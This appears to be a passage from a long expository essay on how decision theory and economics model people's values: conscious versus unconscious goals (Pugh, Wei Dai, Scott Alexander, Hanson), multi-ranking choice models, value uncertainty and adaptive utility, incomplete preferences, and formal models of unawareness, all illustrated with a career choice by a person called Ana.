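There is no evidence that the worm knows its own goals, and it has no way to report them. Its consistency must therefore come from something other than self-knowledge, and a tendency to eat more of a food when it is easier to get is enough to produce it. So if people are less consistent than worms, ignorance of their own goals doesn't explain the difference, because worms are at least as ignorant.

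Awareness may even make people less consistent. The smoker is conflicted because she knows that she wants to smoke and disapproves of it. If she had never noticed the desire, she might have smoked every day, and a simple utility function would have fitted her choices well without representing what she values.

People's unawareness of their own goals can therefore cause problems that don't arise with a worm. A function that fits Ana's choices may still conflict with what she says she wants or would endorse. A worm doesn't say what it wants or have a considered view of what it should eat, so a function only has to fit its choices and describe whatever mechanism produces them.

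### Two foods and a human life

The experiment also left out most of what complicates a worm's life. The worms were young adults that had gone without food for an hour or two, and each had 12 minutes to eat from two streams while a clamp held it in place. Outside the channel, worms sometimes leave food to look for a mate, or must decide whether to cross a potentially lethal chemical barrier to reach food. The function that Katzen and colleagues fitted doesn't cover those choices, and they note that even other pairs of bacteria still need testing.

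A comparable human experiment would give 203 hungry people one meal each, let them choose how much of two foods to eat, and check only the group averages for contradictions. People might well pass that test. But Ana's choice of career involves money, interest, status and her father's admiration, and the importance of each may change over the years she lives with the result.

To test whether worms are really more consistent than people, researchers would have to give the same worm many budgets, preferably with more than two kinds of goods. Katzen and colleagues kept their trials short because a worm's preferences might change as it filled up. In a longer experiment, researchers would have to decide whether a change in what a worm eats shows inconsistency or only a change in its hunger.

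## Whose values count when conscious and unconscious goals conflict?

Unlike a worm, Ana can disagree with the utility function that fits her choices. Suppose she is about to accept a teaching post because she expects to enjoy it more than research. Then her father asks her to bring news of her career to a family dinner, and she begins to find fault with the post. The goals she can name favour teaching, but she is unaware that she also wants her father's admiration, which favours research. Her utility function could give this goal as much weight as it has in her choices, less weight, or none.

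### Built-in and learned values

George Edgin Pugh worked on computerised decision systems, which people used for tasks such as planning investments and scheduling factories. Such a system predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores each outcome by how desirable it is, and picks the action with the highest score. In the 1970s Pugh argued that the human brain works in much the same way. In *Human Values, Free Will, and the Conscious Mind*, Pugh (1976) calls the standards that a designer builds into a system its primary values. Secondary values are those the system develops for itself because they make good decisions easier to find.

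*Values and the Theory of Motivation* (Pugh, 1979) uses chess as an example. The only real aim of the game is checkmate, but players can rarely calculate that far ahead, so they give each piece a value to judge exchanges. These values are useful only as a guide to winning, so a player who sees that she can force checkmate by giving up her queen should give it up.

Pugh thought that evolution supplied people's primary values, which we experience as feelings such as pain, hunger, pride and shame. Moral principles, social norms and personal rules are secondary values, which people learn from experience and from each other. He added that a person may not know that her primary values exist. The brain attaches these feelings to an experience before it becomes conscious, much as it adds depth to what we see. On this account, research looks like the better career to Ana without her noticing a desire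 for admiration and working out that research would satisfy it.

Pugh also held that all these feelings contribute to a single scale of pleasure and displeasure, so one utility function could cover them. On this view, someone who wants to stay in bed but thinks she ought to help a neighbour is weighing her dislike of unnecessary effort against her wish to be accepted and admired.

Suppose Ana would name honesty as one of her values. Pugh ultimately judges such a principle by whether it leads to outcomes that score well on the primary values. If a lie would win her lasting admiration and nobody would ever find out, then on his account telling the truth would be a mistake, like keeping the queen and missing checkmate in chess. But a chess player will regret missing checkmate when someone points it out, and Ana may not regret telling the truth even after learning what the lie would have won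 her. She may now value honesty for its own sake, even if it began as a way of winning approval.

Pugh based his theory largely on similarities between brains and the systems he worked on, and conceded that parts of it were speculative. Even if he was right about where values come from, it wouldn't follow that only the built-in ones count.

### Wei Dai's two-part model

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) imagines an agent whose mind has an unconscious part and a conscious part. The unconscious part is built to want only health, sex, status and power. It can give the conscious part pleasure or pain and rewrite the conscious part's goals, but the conscious part controls everything the agent says and does. The conscious part seeks pleasure, avoids pain and pursues whatever other goals it currently has, normally without knowing what the unconscious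 part is doing.

For example, the agent might be obsessed with number theory because the unconscious part has found that mathematics is a good way to gain status. When politics becomes a better way, the unconscious part changes the goal, and the agent suddenly decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and turns to politics and philanthropy.

This agent is sincere when he says he loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part of him that speaks is unaware of his search for status. The model would also explain why some people honestly seek power for altruistic reasons and lose their altruism once their power is secure. Dai calls it a toy model and says it leaves out weakness of will. He offers the model as a test for anyone who claims to have a method of extracting people's real preferences. Any such method has to give an answer for the mathematician, and Dai considers three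 possible answers.

One option is to treat the mathematician as a single agent whose real values are health, sex, status and power, and his love of mathematics as only a means to these. Every mind contains processes that work on small tasks, and nobody counts their aims among the person's values. On this view, the conscious part is just another such process. But those processes aren't conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part also controls what the agent does, so it might be able to free itself. Dai imagines it launching an altruistic AI before the unconscious part has time to delete its altruism.

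Another answer is to count only the conscious part's values. These are unstable, so someone using this method might conclude that the mathematician values number theory if they consult him in March, but politics if they consult him in April. Dai thinks it is wrong for the result to depend on the date.

Readers who commented on his essay disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that people want some things for their own sake even though they came to want them largely by chance, as when they fall in love. Another warned against protecting conscious goals from change, because a boy with fixed goals would spend his life wanting sweets and video games and avoiding girls. A third was glad to have outgrown such goals, but thought the change had been a disaster for his younger self, almost like dying. We can't decide whether the change was good without already favouring either the boy's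 values or the man's.

The remaining possibility is a compromise between the two parts. We could add up their utilities, but a utility function has no fixed scale, and the result depends on the scales we choose. Suppose the unconscious part gives politics 6 and mathematics 2, and the conscious part gives politics 3 and mathematics 5. Politics wins by 9 to 7. If we triple the conscious part's numbers, which changes none of its preferences, mathematics wins by 17 to 15. To choose between these scales, we need a way to compare how strongly the two parts want things, and their preferences don't provide one.

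Dai associates the idea of compromise with the economist Robin Hanson, but says he doesn't understand the reasons for it. Hanson replied that the two parts conflict because the unconscious part adjusts the conscious part's goals slowly and imprecisely, and the conscious part can't foresee the adjustments. Both would benefit if the conscious part's goals were closer to what the unconscious part ultimately wants, because they would then need less adjusting. For example, the mathematician might choose work that interests him and also brings lasting status.

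Hanson saw a drawback to having conscious goals that match unconscious ones. Hypocrisy helps people win friends and allies, and someone whose goals matched would have to be more honest about them. Dai then asked whether a conscious part that could take over completely would owe the unconscious part anything. Hanson answered that neither part of a human mind could function without the other, and he was reluctant to guess about a completely redesigned mind. His argument gives each part a reason to cooperate while they depend on each other, but it doesn't show that the goals of both parts matter in themselves.

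Other commenters doubted that the unconscious part is an agent. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky found it easier to think of a human being as a slave with no master. In his view, evolution shaped the influences on our conscious goals, but those influences no longer serve a coherent purpose outside the environment in which we evolved. He felt no obligation to treat them as a person. Another commenter complained that the model explains one human being by putting two smaller ones inside him.

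Psychology experiments on self-knowledge also give little support to the idea of a hidden planner, since they mostly show that people fail to notice some influences on particular choices. If Ana's wish for her father's admiration is only one of many influences on her, there is no second agent to bargain with, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give that wish.

### The case for the conscious mind

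In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander discusses people who say they want to stop drinking but keep drinking. The economist Bryan Caplan suspects that many of them really prefer to drink, and say otherwise because people judge drinkers more harshly if they show no remorse.

Alexander replies that people struggle with themselves in private too. He has tried techniques for overcoming procrastination without telling anyone, so he could not have been trying to impress anybody. If his wish to work is a pretence, he consciously believes it himself. He concludes that Caplan's view and the ordinary view differ only in which preference counts as real, since in both the conscious mind determines what the drinker says and the unconscious mind determines what he does.

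Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, takes account of morality and has experiences. Unconscious minds do not, he argues, "so who cares what they think?" Hanson objected that Alexander assumes unconscious minds lack these features. He also objected that describing conscious goals as the person's own takes for granted what Alexander had to show.

Alexander replied that his unconscious mind makes him flee haunted houses even though he doesn't believe in ghosts. He also has obsessive-compulsive disorder and often feels that he must do something like close a door 82 times, an urge he attributes to faulty brain circuits. He saw no more reason to respect his other unconscious urges than this one.

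Hanson said that this was only the conscious mind's opinion of itself. Alexander answered that one could dismiss any belief that way, including his belief that he understands evolution better than a creationist. He is right that he can judge only by his own reasoning. But Hanson was also asking for a comparison, and a list of one side's failures doesn't provide one. Conscious plans can fail too. If someone decides on a well-paid career because she thinks she should want it, then keeps putting off her applications because she would hate the work, her reluctance may be a better guide than her plan.

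Another commenter argued that people notice the behaviour that causes them trouble but overlook what they get from it. A man who says he wants to stop drinking may still want the relaxation that drink gives him. If so, one utility function over relaxation and health could represent both his wish to drink and his wish to stop, without assigning them to separate minds. It might rank a less harmful way to relax above drinking.

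We can explain some apparent conflicts between goals without a theory of the unconscious. Alexander describes a wealthy woman who supports higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling car. A commenter pointed out that one car makes no noticeable difference to the environment, whereas a tax makes everyone contribute. She can therefore consistently want both the tax and the car.

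### Would you press the button?

Alexander later proposed a way to tell preferences from urges. A woman on a diet feels tempted by a cookie in front of her. If she could press a button to teleport a cookie from a shop into her stomach, she would feel no urge to press it. If another button would remove her craving, she would press it without hesitation. Alexander concludes that she has an urge to eat the cookie but no preference for having eaten it. By contrast, a boy who dreams of becoming an astronaut would press a button that made him one and refuse to press a button that took away his dream.

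The test works because losing a goal usually makes you less likely to achieve it. Suppose the boy has a 10 percent chance of becoming an astronaut if he keeps wanting to, and no chance otherwise. If he gives that career a utility of 50 and any other career 0, pressing the button would lower his expected utility by 0.1 × 50 = 5. The dieter loses nothing she cares about when her craving disappears.

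But people might also press the button because a desire hurts. Someone in love may see only a 1 percent chance that the other person will ever love her back. If that outcome is worth 50 to her, keeping her love is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. She will press if the relief is worth more than that, even though her love is hardly a mere urge like the dieter's craving. The answer can also depend on when we ask. A man preparing for a job interview might gladly lose his desire to browse the internet, but want to keep it afterward, when he needs to unwind.

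The test has a more basic flaw as a way of choosing between conscious and unconscious goals. The conscious part presses the button, so the test assumes that the conscious part's judgement is the one that counts. Dai's mathematician would refuse to give up his love of number theory, but if he found out that he also sought status, he might happily remove that desire. Under the test, his love of number theory would count as a preference and his search for status as an urge, even though the search for status lasts longer and is the reason he took up mathematics. If the unconscious part could press the button, it would probably make the opposite choices.

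Ana can't apply the test to a desire she doesn't know she has, so somebody would first have to tell her about it. Her answer would show whether she accepts the desire once she knows about it, which is useful if we want her utility function to represent the values she would endorse.

Alexander also argued against bargaining with the unconscious, which he compared to offering tornadoes a few empty villages if they agreed to leave the rest alone. A tornado has no desire to destroy villages and can't keep an agreement. He conceded that suppressing every urge can backfire, just as putting out every small wildfire leaves more fuel for a large one. By that reasoning, Ana might sometimes give in to her wish for admiration to keep it under control, but she would have no obligation to satisfy it.

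### Many competing goals

The psychologists Huang and Bargh divide a person into many goals rather than a conscious and an unconscious mind. In *The Selfish Goal* (2014), they argue that an active goal steers a person's attention and behaviour towards achieving it, even if she is unaware of the goal or it doesn't serve her overall interests. The goal therefore influences her as if it were selfish. Because different goals are active at different times, her behaviour can look inconsistent.

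While Ana's wish to impress her father is active, she might notice the prestige of every post she reads about. Later, when she wants interesting work, she might skim past prestige and study the duties. On this theory, neither goal represents her as a whole. Asking whether to favor her conscious or unconscious goals would not help, because both kinds work in similar ways and either can harm her interests.

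The theory takes its name from Richard Dawkins's idea of the selfish gene, that natural selection favours genes that get themselves copied, even at a cost to the organism that carries them. In a published commentary, *The validity of Dawkins's selfish gene theory*, Mattei (2014) objects that Dawkins's idea is unproven and that the theory overemphasises unconscious processes in decision making. The first objection affects the theory's account of how goals evolved more than its claims about how they work now. The second is more serious, because the theory predicts that unconscious goals can guide behaviour, and later researchers had mixed results when they tried to replicate Bargh's own experiments on triggering goals without people's awareness.

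### How much can several rankings explain?

If a person has several sets of goals, we could give her several utility functions. When she chooses from a short list of options that don't involve lotteries, each function simply ranks the options. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) investigated how many patterns of choice a set of rankings can explain. By their definition, the rankings explain a choice if at least one of them puts the chosen option above all the others available.

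Suppose we know what Ana would choose from any combination of research, teaching and office work. There are three pairs and one menu with all three careers, so she could follow any of 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns. A single ranking explains only six of these, one for each way of ordering the careers. Two rankings are always enough. If teaching is not what she chooses from the full menu, for example, these two will explain whatever else she does:

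- research ≻ teaching ≻ office work
- office work ≻ teaching ≻ research

Whenever she picks research or office work, her choice is first in one of the rankings. If she picks teaching from a pair, the career missing from the pair is first in one ranking and teaching is second, so teaching is the best available option according to that ranking.

The same method works for any number of options N and needs at most N − 1 rankings. We take an option that Ana doesn't choose from the full menu, put it second in every ranking, and put each of the other options first in one ranking. Whatever Ana chose, a modeller could fit two rankings to her choices and call one conscious and the other unconscious, so the fit isn't evidence about her mind.

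Explaining someone's choices with a few rankings is more informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues proved that, as the number of options (N) grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain approaches zero. If two rankings explain all of someone's choices among 20 jobs, we have probably found some order in those choices.

Even so, the number of rankings isn't a reliable guide to the number of motives. Suppose Ana scores three jobs as follows:

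| Job | Interest | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 6 | 4 |
| Research | 5 | 8 |
| Writing poetry | 9 | 1 |

She might choose the most interesting job available unless its status is below 2, in which case she takes the job with the highest status. If she can choose only between teaching and research, she takes teaching. If poetry is also available, it is the most interesting job but its status is below 2, so she chooses research. Adding an option that she rejects has changed her choice between the other two. No single ranking of the jobs can explain this, but separate rankings for interest and status can.

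Now suppose she chooses the most interesting job if its interest is above 7, and otherwise the job with the highest status. She still cares about both interest and status, but a single ranking explains all her choices, with poetry first, research second and teaching third. Kalai and colleagues give general versions of both rules, with morality and self-interest in place of interest and status.

The method also handles compromises badly. A voter might always pick the middle candidate on a scale from left to right. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such a voter might be balancing two opposed motives each time. But explaining the choices by separate rankings takes more than N − 6√N rankings for N candidates, or more than 9,400 for 10,000 candidates. It takes so many because the method lets only one ranking govern each choice, whereas a compromise depends on both motives at once.

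To explain anything about a person with several utility functions, we therefore need to restrict how the functions combine. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* considers models in which the available options influence how a person combines her utility functions, subject to a few simple conditions. The paper shows that, with one further condition on the scale of the functions, almost any pattern of choice needs at most five "reasons" for every "mistake", meaning a departure from what a single ranking would produce. Other economists assume that people apply their rankings in a fixed order, perhaps using status to eliminate some jobs and interest to choose among the rest. Even then, more than one pair of rankings will usually fit the same choices.

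These restrictions can make a model of divided motives testable, but they don't determine whose values count. A model might show that Ana rejects every job below a certain status before she considers how interesting it is. She could accept this as part of what she wants from a career, or see it as a habit she would like to break.

### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Behavioural economists often treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what she would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly, and use those preferences to judge what is good for her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification. They argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that this picture makes no psychological or philosophical sense.

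The difficulty is clearest when someone chooses inconsistently without making any error in reasoning. If Ana's choice between research and teaching changes only because her attention shifts between status and interest, she couldn't work out how much attention to give each by reasoning better. An economist who says the real Ana would choose teaching has to explain where that preference comes from.

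Correcting false beliefs can create a similar problem. A commenter on Dai's essay described a man whose goals and identity depended on his delusions. If we removed all his false beliefs, very little of his goals and identity might remain, and we might have no principled way to decide what he would value instead.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned three claims he took Infante and colleagues to be making: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He also distinguished his own view of welfare from the views they criticized. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues clarified what they meant by behavioural welfare economics and accepted that Hausman doesn't fully endorse it.

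A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification doesn't require an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). An economist who relies on structural rationality can look for a coherent version of Ana's preferences without claiming that some part of her already has coherent preferences.

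This avoids the inner agent, but there may be several coherent versions. Suppose Ana prefers research to teaching, teaching to office work, and office work to research. She can make these preferences consistent by reversing any one of them:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Office work over research | Research, teaching, office work |
| Research over teaching | Teaching, office work, research |
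| Teaching over office work | Office work, research, teaching |

Each repair changes one preference and puts a different career first. All three orders are equally coherent, so structural rationality gives Ana no reason to choose one over another, even if she knows which of her preferences comes from her wish to impress her father.

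## Can decision theory describe someone who does not know their own values?

Ana may not know what she wants in one of two ways. She may suspect that she cares about status without being sure. This is value uncertainty, where she has several possible values in mind but doesn't know which are hers. Or she may care about status without it ever having occurred to her that she does, which is unawareness. Decision theory can treat value uncertainty much like uncertainty about the weather. Unawareness is harder because Ana can't assign a probability to something she has never considered.

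### One's own utility as an unknown

In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that people learn their utility functions from experience, just as they learn other facts. They quoted Herbert Simon's remark that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

Suppose again that Ana's colleagues will know which career she chooses. Teaching is worth 6 to her. Research is worth 8 if she cares about status and 5 if she doesn't, and she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The expected utility of research is then

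0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5,

so she should choose it over teaching. But if she could find out first whether she cares about status, she would choose research if she does (8) and teaching if she doesn't (6). On average this is worth

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7,

so finding out gains her 0.5. She should be willing to spend time or money on it as long as that costs her less than 0.5 in utility. In general, if θ is a candidate set of values and a is an option, the gain is

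Σ P(θ) · maxₐ u(a, θ) − maxₐ Σ P(θ) · u(a, θ).

In the first term, she chooses after learning θ, and in the second, she chooses before. Ana gains the most from learning θ when the probability that she cares about status is one third. Research and teaching are then both worth 6, and the gain is about 0.67.

Real evidence about one's values is seldom conclusive. Suppose Ana gives a public lecture to see whether she enjoys the attention. She has an 80 percent chance of enjoying it if she cares about status and a 20 percent chance if she doesn't. If she enjoys it, the probability that she cares about status rises to 0.8, and research is worth 5 + 3 × 0.8 = 7.4. If she doesn't, the probability falls to 0.2 and research is worth 5.6, less than teaching, so she should teach. The two results are equally likely, so she can expect 6.7 on average, 0.2 more than without the lecture. If the chances were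 60 and 40 percent, she would gain nothing from the lecture, because research would still be worth 6.2 after a disappointing result and she would choose it anyway.

When Ana makes only one choice and can't learn anything first, value uncertainty makes no difference to the theory. She can use the average of 6.5 as if it were her known utility. With several choices, it can be best to start with an option that looks worse. Suppose Ana thinks the chance that she cares about status is only 0.25, and she is planning two years of work with the same utilities each year. Research is worth 5.75 in the first year, less than the 6 for teaching. But a year of research will show her what she values, so she can choose the better option for the second year, which will be worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5 on average. Starting with research gives her 12.25 over two years, and teaching throughout gives her 12.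 *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information.

If Ana discovers that she doesn't care about status, she will switch to teaching even though her options haven't changed. An economist who assumes that she has always known her utilities will see a contradiction between her two choices, but both make sense if her values stayed the same and her beliefs about them changed.

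Some evidence suggests that people explore like this. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane studied three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. Their model fitted the purchases slightly better when it assumed that shoppers considered what they would learn from trying a brand, rather than only their next wash. But these shoppers may have been learning how well each detergent cleaned, rather than how much they cared about clean clothes.

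### Putting candidate values on one scale

The average of 6.5 makes sense only if the 5 and the 8 are on the same scale. As with the two parts of Wei Dai's mathematician, rescaling one set of utilities can change which option wins. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 10 in the case where she doesn't care about status, teaching beats research 33 to 29.

In Ana's case, the shared scale depends on the assumption that interesting work is worth the same to her whether or not she cares about status. If people who care about status get less out of interesting work, the numbers would have to change, and her preferences within each case would not be enough to work out by how much.

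The computer scientist Craig Boutilier found a solution for cases where every candidate utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. We can give the best outcome the same number in every function, and do the same for the worst. This doesn't work if someone is unsure which outcome is best. A person who has never eaten a banana may not know whether she prefers bananas to apples.

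Another method treats the person's values as part of the outcome. We could ask Ana whether she would rather be a teacher who doesn't care about status, or take a gamble between being a famous researcher who loves status and being an obscure one who craves it. Her answers to enough of these questions would put all these outcomes on one scale. But she can't choose what she cares about, so nobody can offer her the gamble and see what she does.

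### Learning from one's own choices

Ana could also learn what she values by noticing what she chooses. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec modelled people who do this. In their model, a person's dispositions influence her choices, but she can only infer them from what she does. Each option therefore has outcome utility, which comes from what she gets, and diagnostic utility, which comes from what she learns about herself by choosing it. She chooses the option with the highest total.

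Suppose Ana cares about status but would be ashamed to know it. Being certain that she doesn't care about status would add 3 to her utility, and being less certain would add proportionally less. Research has an outcome utility of 8 and teaching has 6. If she takes her choices at face value, choosing research will convince her that she cares about status, and choosing teaching will convince her that she doesn't. Teaching then has a total utility of 6 + 3 = 9, and research has 8. She chooses teaching and wrongly concludes that she doesn't care about status.

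Bodner and Prelec also considered people who allow for this bias. If Ana realises that shame could have pushed her into teaching, the choice tells her less. Suppose that people who don't care about status always teach and people who do care teach half the time, and that she starts out thinking it equally likely that she belongs to either group. By Bayes' rule, choosing to teach raises the probability that she doesn't care about status to

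0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

Teaching is now worth 6 + 3 × 2/3 = 8, the same as research. If people who care about status taught more often than this, teaching would be weaker evidence and they would prefer research. The reverse would be true if they taught less often.

This self-signalling makes Ana's choices less reliable evidence of her values, both for her and for observers. It also means that a utility function over careers can't fully describe her, because the outcomes must include her beliefs about herself.

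### More than one utility function

By giving each possibility a probability of 0.5, Ana assumes that there is a fact about how much she cares about status. But perhaps she has never settled how much status should count. In that case her preferences may be incomplete, meaning that she prefers neither research nor teaching but doesn't rank them equally either.

To represent such preferences, decision theorists replace the single utility function with a set of them. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that this is possible when preferences between lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, even if they are incomplete. For every function u in the set, let EUᵤ be the expected utility that u gives. Then

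A ≽ B exactly when EUᵤ(A) ≥ EUᵤ(B) for every u in the set.

Suppose Ana's set contains every function that makes status worth between 0 and 3. Public research is then worth between 5 and 8, depending on the function, and teaching is worth 6, so she has no preference between them. If office work is worth 3 on every function, she prefers either career to office work. A small pay rise for teaching, worth 0.2, doesn't make her prefer it to research, because research is still worth more on some functions. If she had ranked the two careers equally, the pay rise would have made her prefer teaching.

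London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe a similar theory that the philosopher Isaac Levi published in 1990. Levi thought people might lack settled weights because they haven't had time to reconcile their values, or because no single way of trading them off is correct. London and Mohseni add that some people think it is wrong to weigh certain values at all. Kantians, for example, hold that putting a price on a person violates her dignity.

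Levi's rule is to consider every possible weighting and keep the options that come out best on at least one. We can apply it to the three jobs that Ana scored earlier for interest and status: teaching (6 and 4), research (5 and 8) and writing poetry (9 and 1). If w is the weight of interest and 1 − w is the weight of status, their values are:

- teaching: 4 + 2w
- research: 8 − 3w
- poetry: 1 + 8w

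Research is best when w is below about 0.64, and poetry is best when w is higher. Teaching is never best, so Ana can rule it out without settling on a weight, even though neither of the other jobs beats it on both interest and status. To decide between research and poetry, Levi would have her consult a further value, such as job security. London and Mohseni point out that choices made this way need not fit any single utility function.

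Someone with incomplete preferences can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Ana might swap research for teaching, since she doesn't prefer either, and later swap teaching for a research post that pays slightly less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up worse off according to every function in her set. The economist Truman Bewley dropped completeness and, as Svetlova and van Elst (2012) explain in *How is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, assumed that people tend to stay with the status quo. This prevents Ana's loss, because if she gives up a job only for one that she clearly prefers, she will never make the first swap. But then her career may depend on where she happened to start.

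### Goals that are not on the list

None of these models helps if Ana has never considered that she might want status. She knows what status is, but she assumes that only the work itself matters to her. As far as she can tell, research is worth 5 and teaching is worth 6. She can't average 5 and 8 because she has never considered the 8, and she sees nothing to gain from finding out more about what she wants.

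Giving a probability of zero to wanting status can't represent her unawareness, because someone who gives it zero has considered the idea and rejected it. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and shows how the difference could appear in people's choices. Suppose a job contract promises one bonus if the company wins a patent and another if it doesn't. Someone certain that the company won't win will ignore the first bonus but care about the second. Someone who has never thought about patents may ignore both. Ordinary probabilities can't explain ignoring both, because the probabilities of winning and not winning have to add up to 1.

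This test would be hard to use on Ana's goals. If an economist offered her a bet on whether she cares about status, the offer would make her aware of that possibility.

The standard way to model what people know uses a set of states, each of which describes a way the world might be. An event is the set of states in which something is true, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state that she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that such models have no room for unawareness if it meets three conditions that seem reasonable. In Ana's case these are:

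- Plausibility: if she is unaware that she wants status, she doesn't know that she wants it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of wanting status.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of wanting status, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also contain a rule called necessitation, which says that a person knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose Ana is unaware of wanting status. By AU introspection, she is unaware of her own unawareness. By plausibility, she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of wanting status. But by KU introspection, "Ana doesn't know that she is unaware of wanting status" is true in every state, so by necessitation she does know it. This is a contradiction, so Ana can't be unaware of anything.

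The model treats all statements that are true in every state as the same event. So in the model, if Ana knows that it will either rain or not rain, she must also know every other such statement, even ones about her that she couldn't understand.

Removing necessitation is not enough to solve the problem. Dekel and colleagues also considered models with a different rule, monotonicity, which says that a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. In those models, Ana can be unaware of something only if she knows nothing at all.

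Some theorists still defend the standard approach. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent at least two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that the mistake is the rule of necessitation. Anyone who is unaware of something violates that rule, so nobody can use it to show that the models fail, and a revised version leaves room for unawareness.

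Others use several sets of states instead of one. In the structure Schipper developed with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier, some sets describe the world in more detail than others. The most detailed set might specify whether Ana wants status, while the set she reasons with leaves it out. "Ana wants status" can then be true, false or impossible to express. She knows trivial truths about a subject only if she is aware of it, which removes the contradiction.

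A modeller can therefore describe Ana's unawareness consistently, but somebody other than Ana has to put status on the list.

### Knowing that something is missing

People often fall between these extremes. Ana may notice that some interesting jobs appeal to her and others don't, without being able to say what makes the difference. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, developed a logic for people in this position. Their example is a buyer who has heard that quantum computers differ from ordinary ones but doesn't know of the property that distinguishes them. We can write Ana's version as

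K ∃P ∀x (Appealing(x) ⇔ Interesting(x) ∧ P(x)).

This means Ana knows (K) that there is some property P such that any job x appeals to her exactly when it is interesting and has P. In this logic, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation she considers possible and she is aware of all the terms in it. P is a placeholder, so Ana can know the statement without having a name for the property. The property might be that other people will admire the job.

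She can also reason about the missing property. If she knows that only jobs at famous institutions have it, she can conclude that other jobs won't appeal to her. Halpern and Piermont's buyer can go further by substituting another concept for the one she lacks. If she knows that one company's machines are exactly the kind she doesn't want, she can demand a contract that lets her return any computer of that kind. Similarly, Ana might realise that the jobs that appeal to her are the interesting ones like her cousin's. She can then give those jobs a utility of 8 and calculate as before, although she will go wrong if a job is like her cousin's but nobody admires it.

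Someone who suspects that she doesn't fully know her own tastes may also try to keep her options open. In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed how to represent this. He considered preferences between menus, from which a person will choose one option later. Suppose one training course qualifies Ana only to teach, another only to do research, and a third for both. If she will know by the end of the course whether she cares about status, the courses have these values:

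| Course | If status doesn't matter to her | If status matters to her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching only | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Research only | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Both | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The combined course is worth 0.5 more than the research course, and this difference equals the gain from finding out her utilities for the two careers before she chooses. If she already knew those utilities, the combined course would be worth only as much as the better career, so one fixed utility function can't explain why she strictly prefers the combined course.

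Kreps did not assume that people can list their possible future tastes. He started from their preferences between menus and assumed that:

- adding options never makes a menu worse;
- if adding some options to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes it no better when the menu also contains other options.

From these assumptions he proved that a person chooses between menus as if maximising

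V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s),

where x is a menu, b is an option on it and s is a possible future taste. For each taste, the formula takes the utility of the best option on the menu, and it adds up the results. The chance of each taste is already part of U, so in Ana's case we would halve the figures in the table before adding.

The modeller constructs the tastes in this formula, and Ana's choices don't reveal which ones she has in mind. Svetlova and van Elst report that many different sets of tastes can fit the same preferences. In 2001 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini addressed this by letting people choose between menus of lotteries. They also allowed people to prefer smaller menus, as someone on a diet might prefer a restaurant that serves no dessert.

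Kreps's model shows that people can act sensibly on tastes they can't describe. But Ana will choose the longer course for its flexibility only if she suspects that her tastes might surprise her. If she is completely unaware of wanting status, she will expect to teach and will see no point in the longer course.

### Revising beliefs after becoming aware

Suppose a friend suggests to Ana that she cares about status. She can't update her beliefs in the usual way, because Bayes' rule requires a prior probability and she never had one for that possibility. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a more general rule, in which she first extends her old probabilities to cover the new possibilities and then updates as usual.

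His example is a patient who thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 or C with probability 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. If the patient divides the 1/4 equally between the variants, he removes 1/8 and rescales the rest to 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. He could have divided the 1/4 differently, but A must remain twice as likely as B, because the news isn't evidence for one over the other.

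The rule helps less when a discovery bears on every possibility a person had already considered. Ana might have had three explanations for disliking a post: dull work, low pay and a long commute. Wanting status could change how likely she finds each of them. Piermont shows that the rule then requires almost nothing except that she still consider impossible whatever she had thought impossible before.

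### When is it worth examining one's values?

Cyert and DeGroot's calculation requires Ana to know which values she might have. London and Mohseni have a theorem that applies even if she doesn't know what she will discover. They model reflection as dividing an option into more specific ones. For example, Ana might realise that "take a research post" covers both publishing under her own name and doing confidential work for a company.

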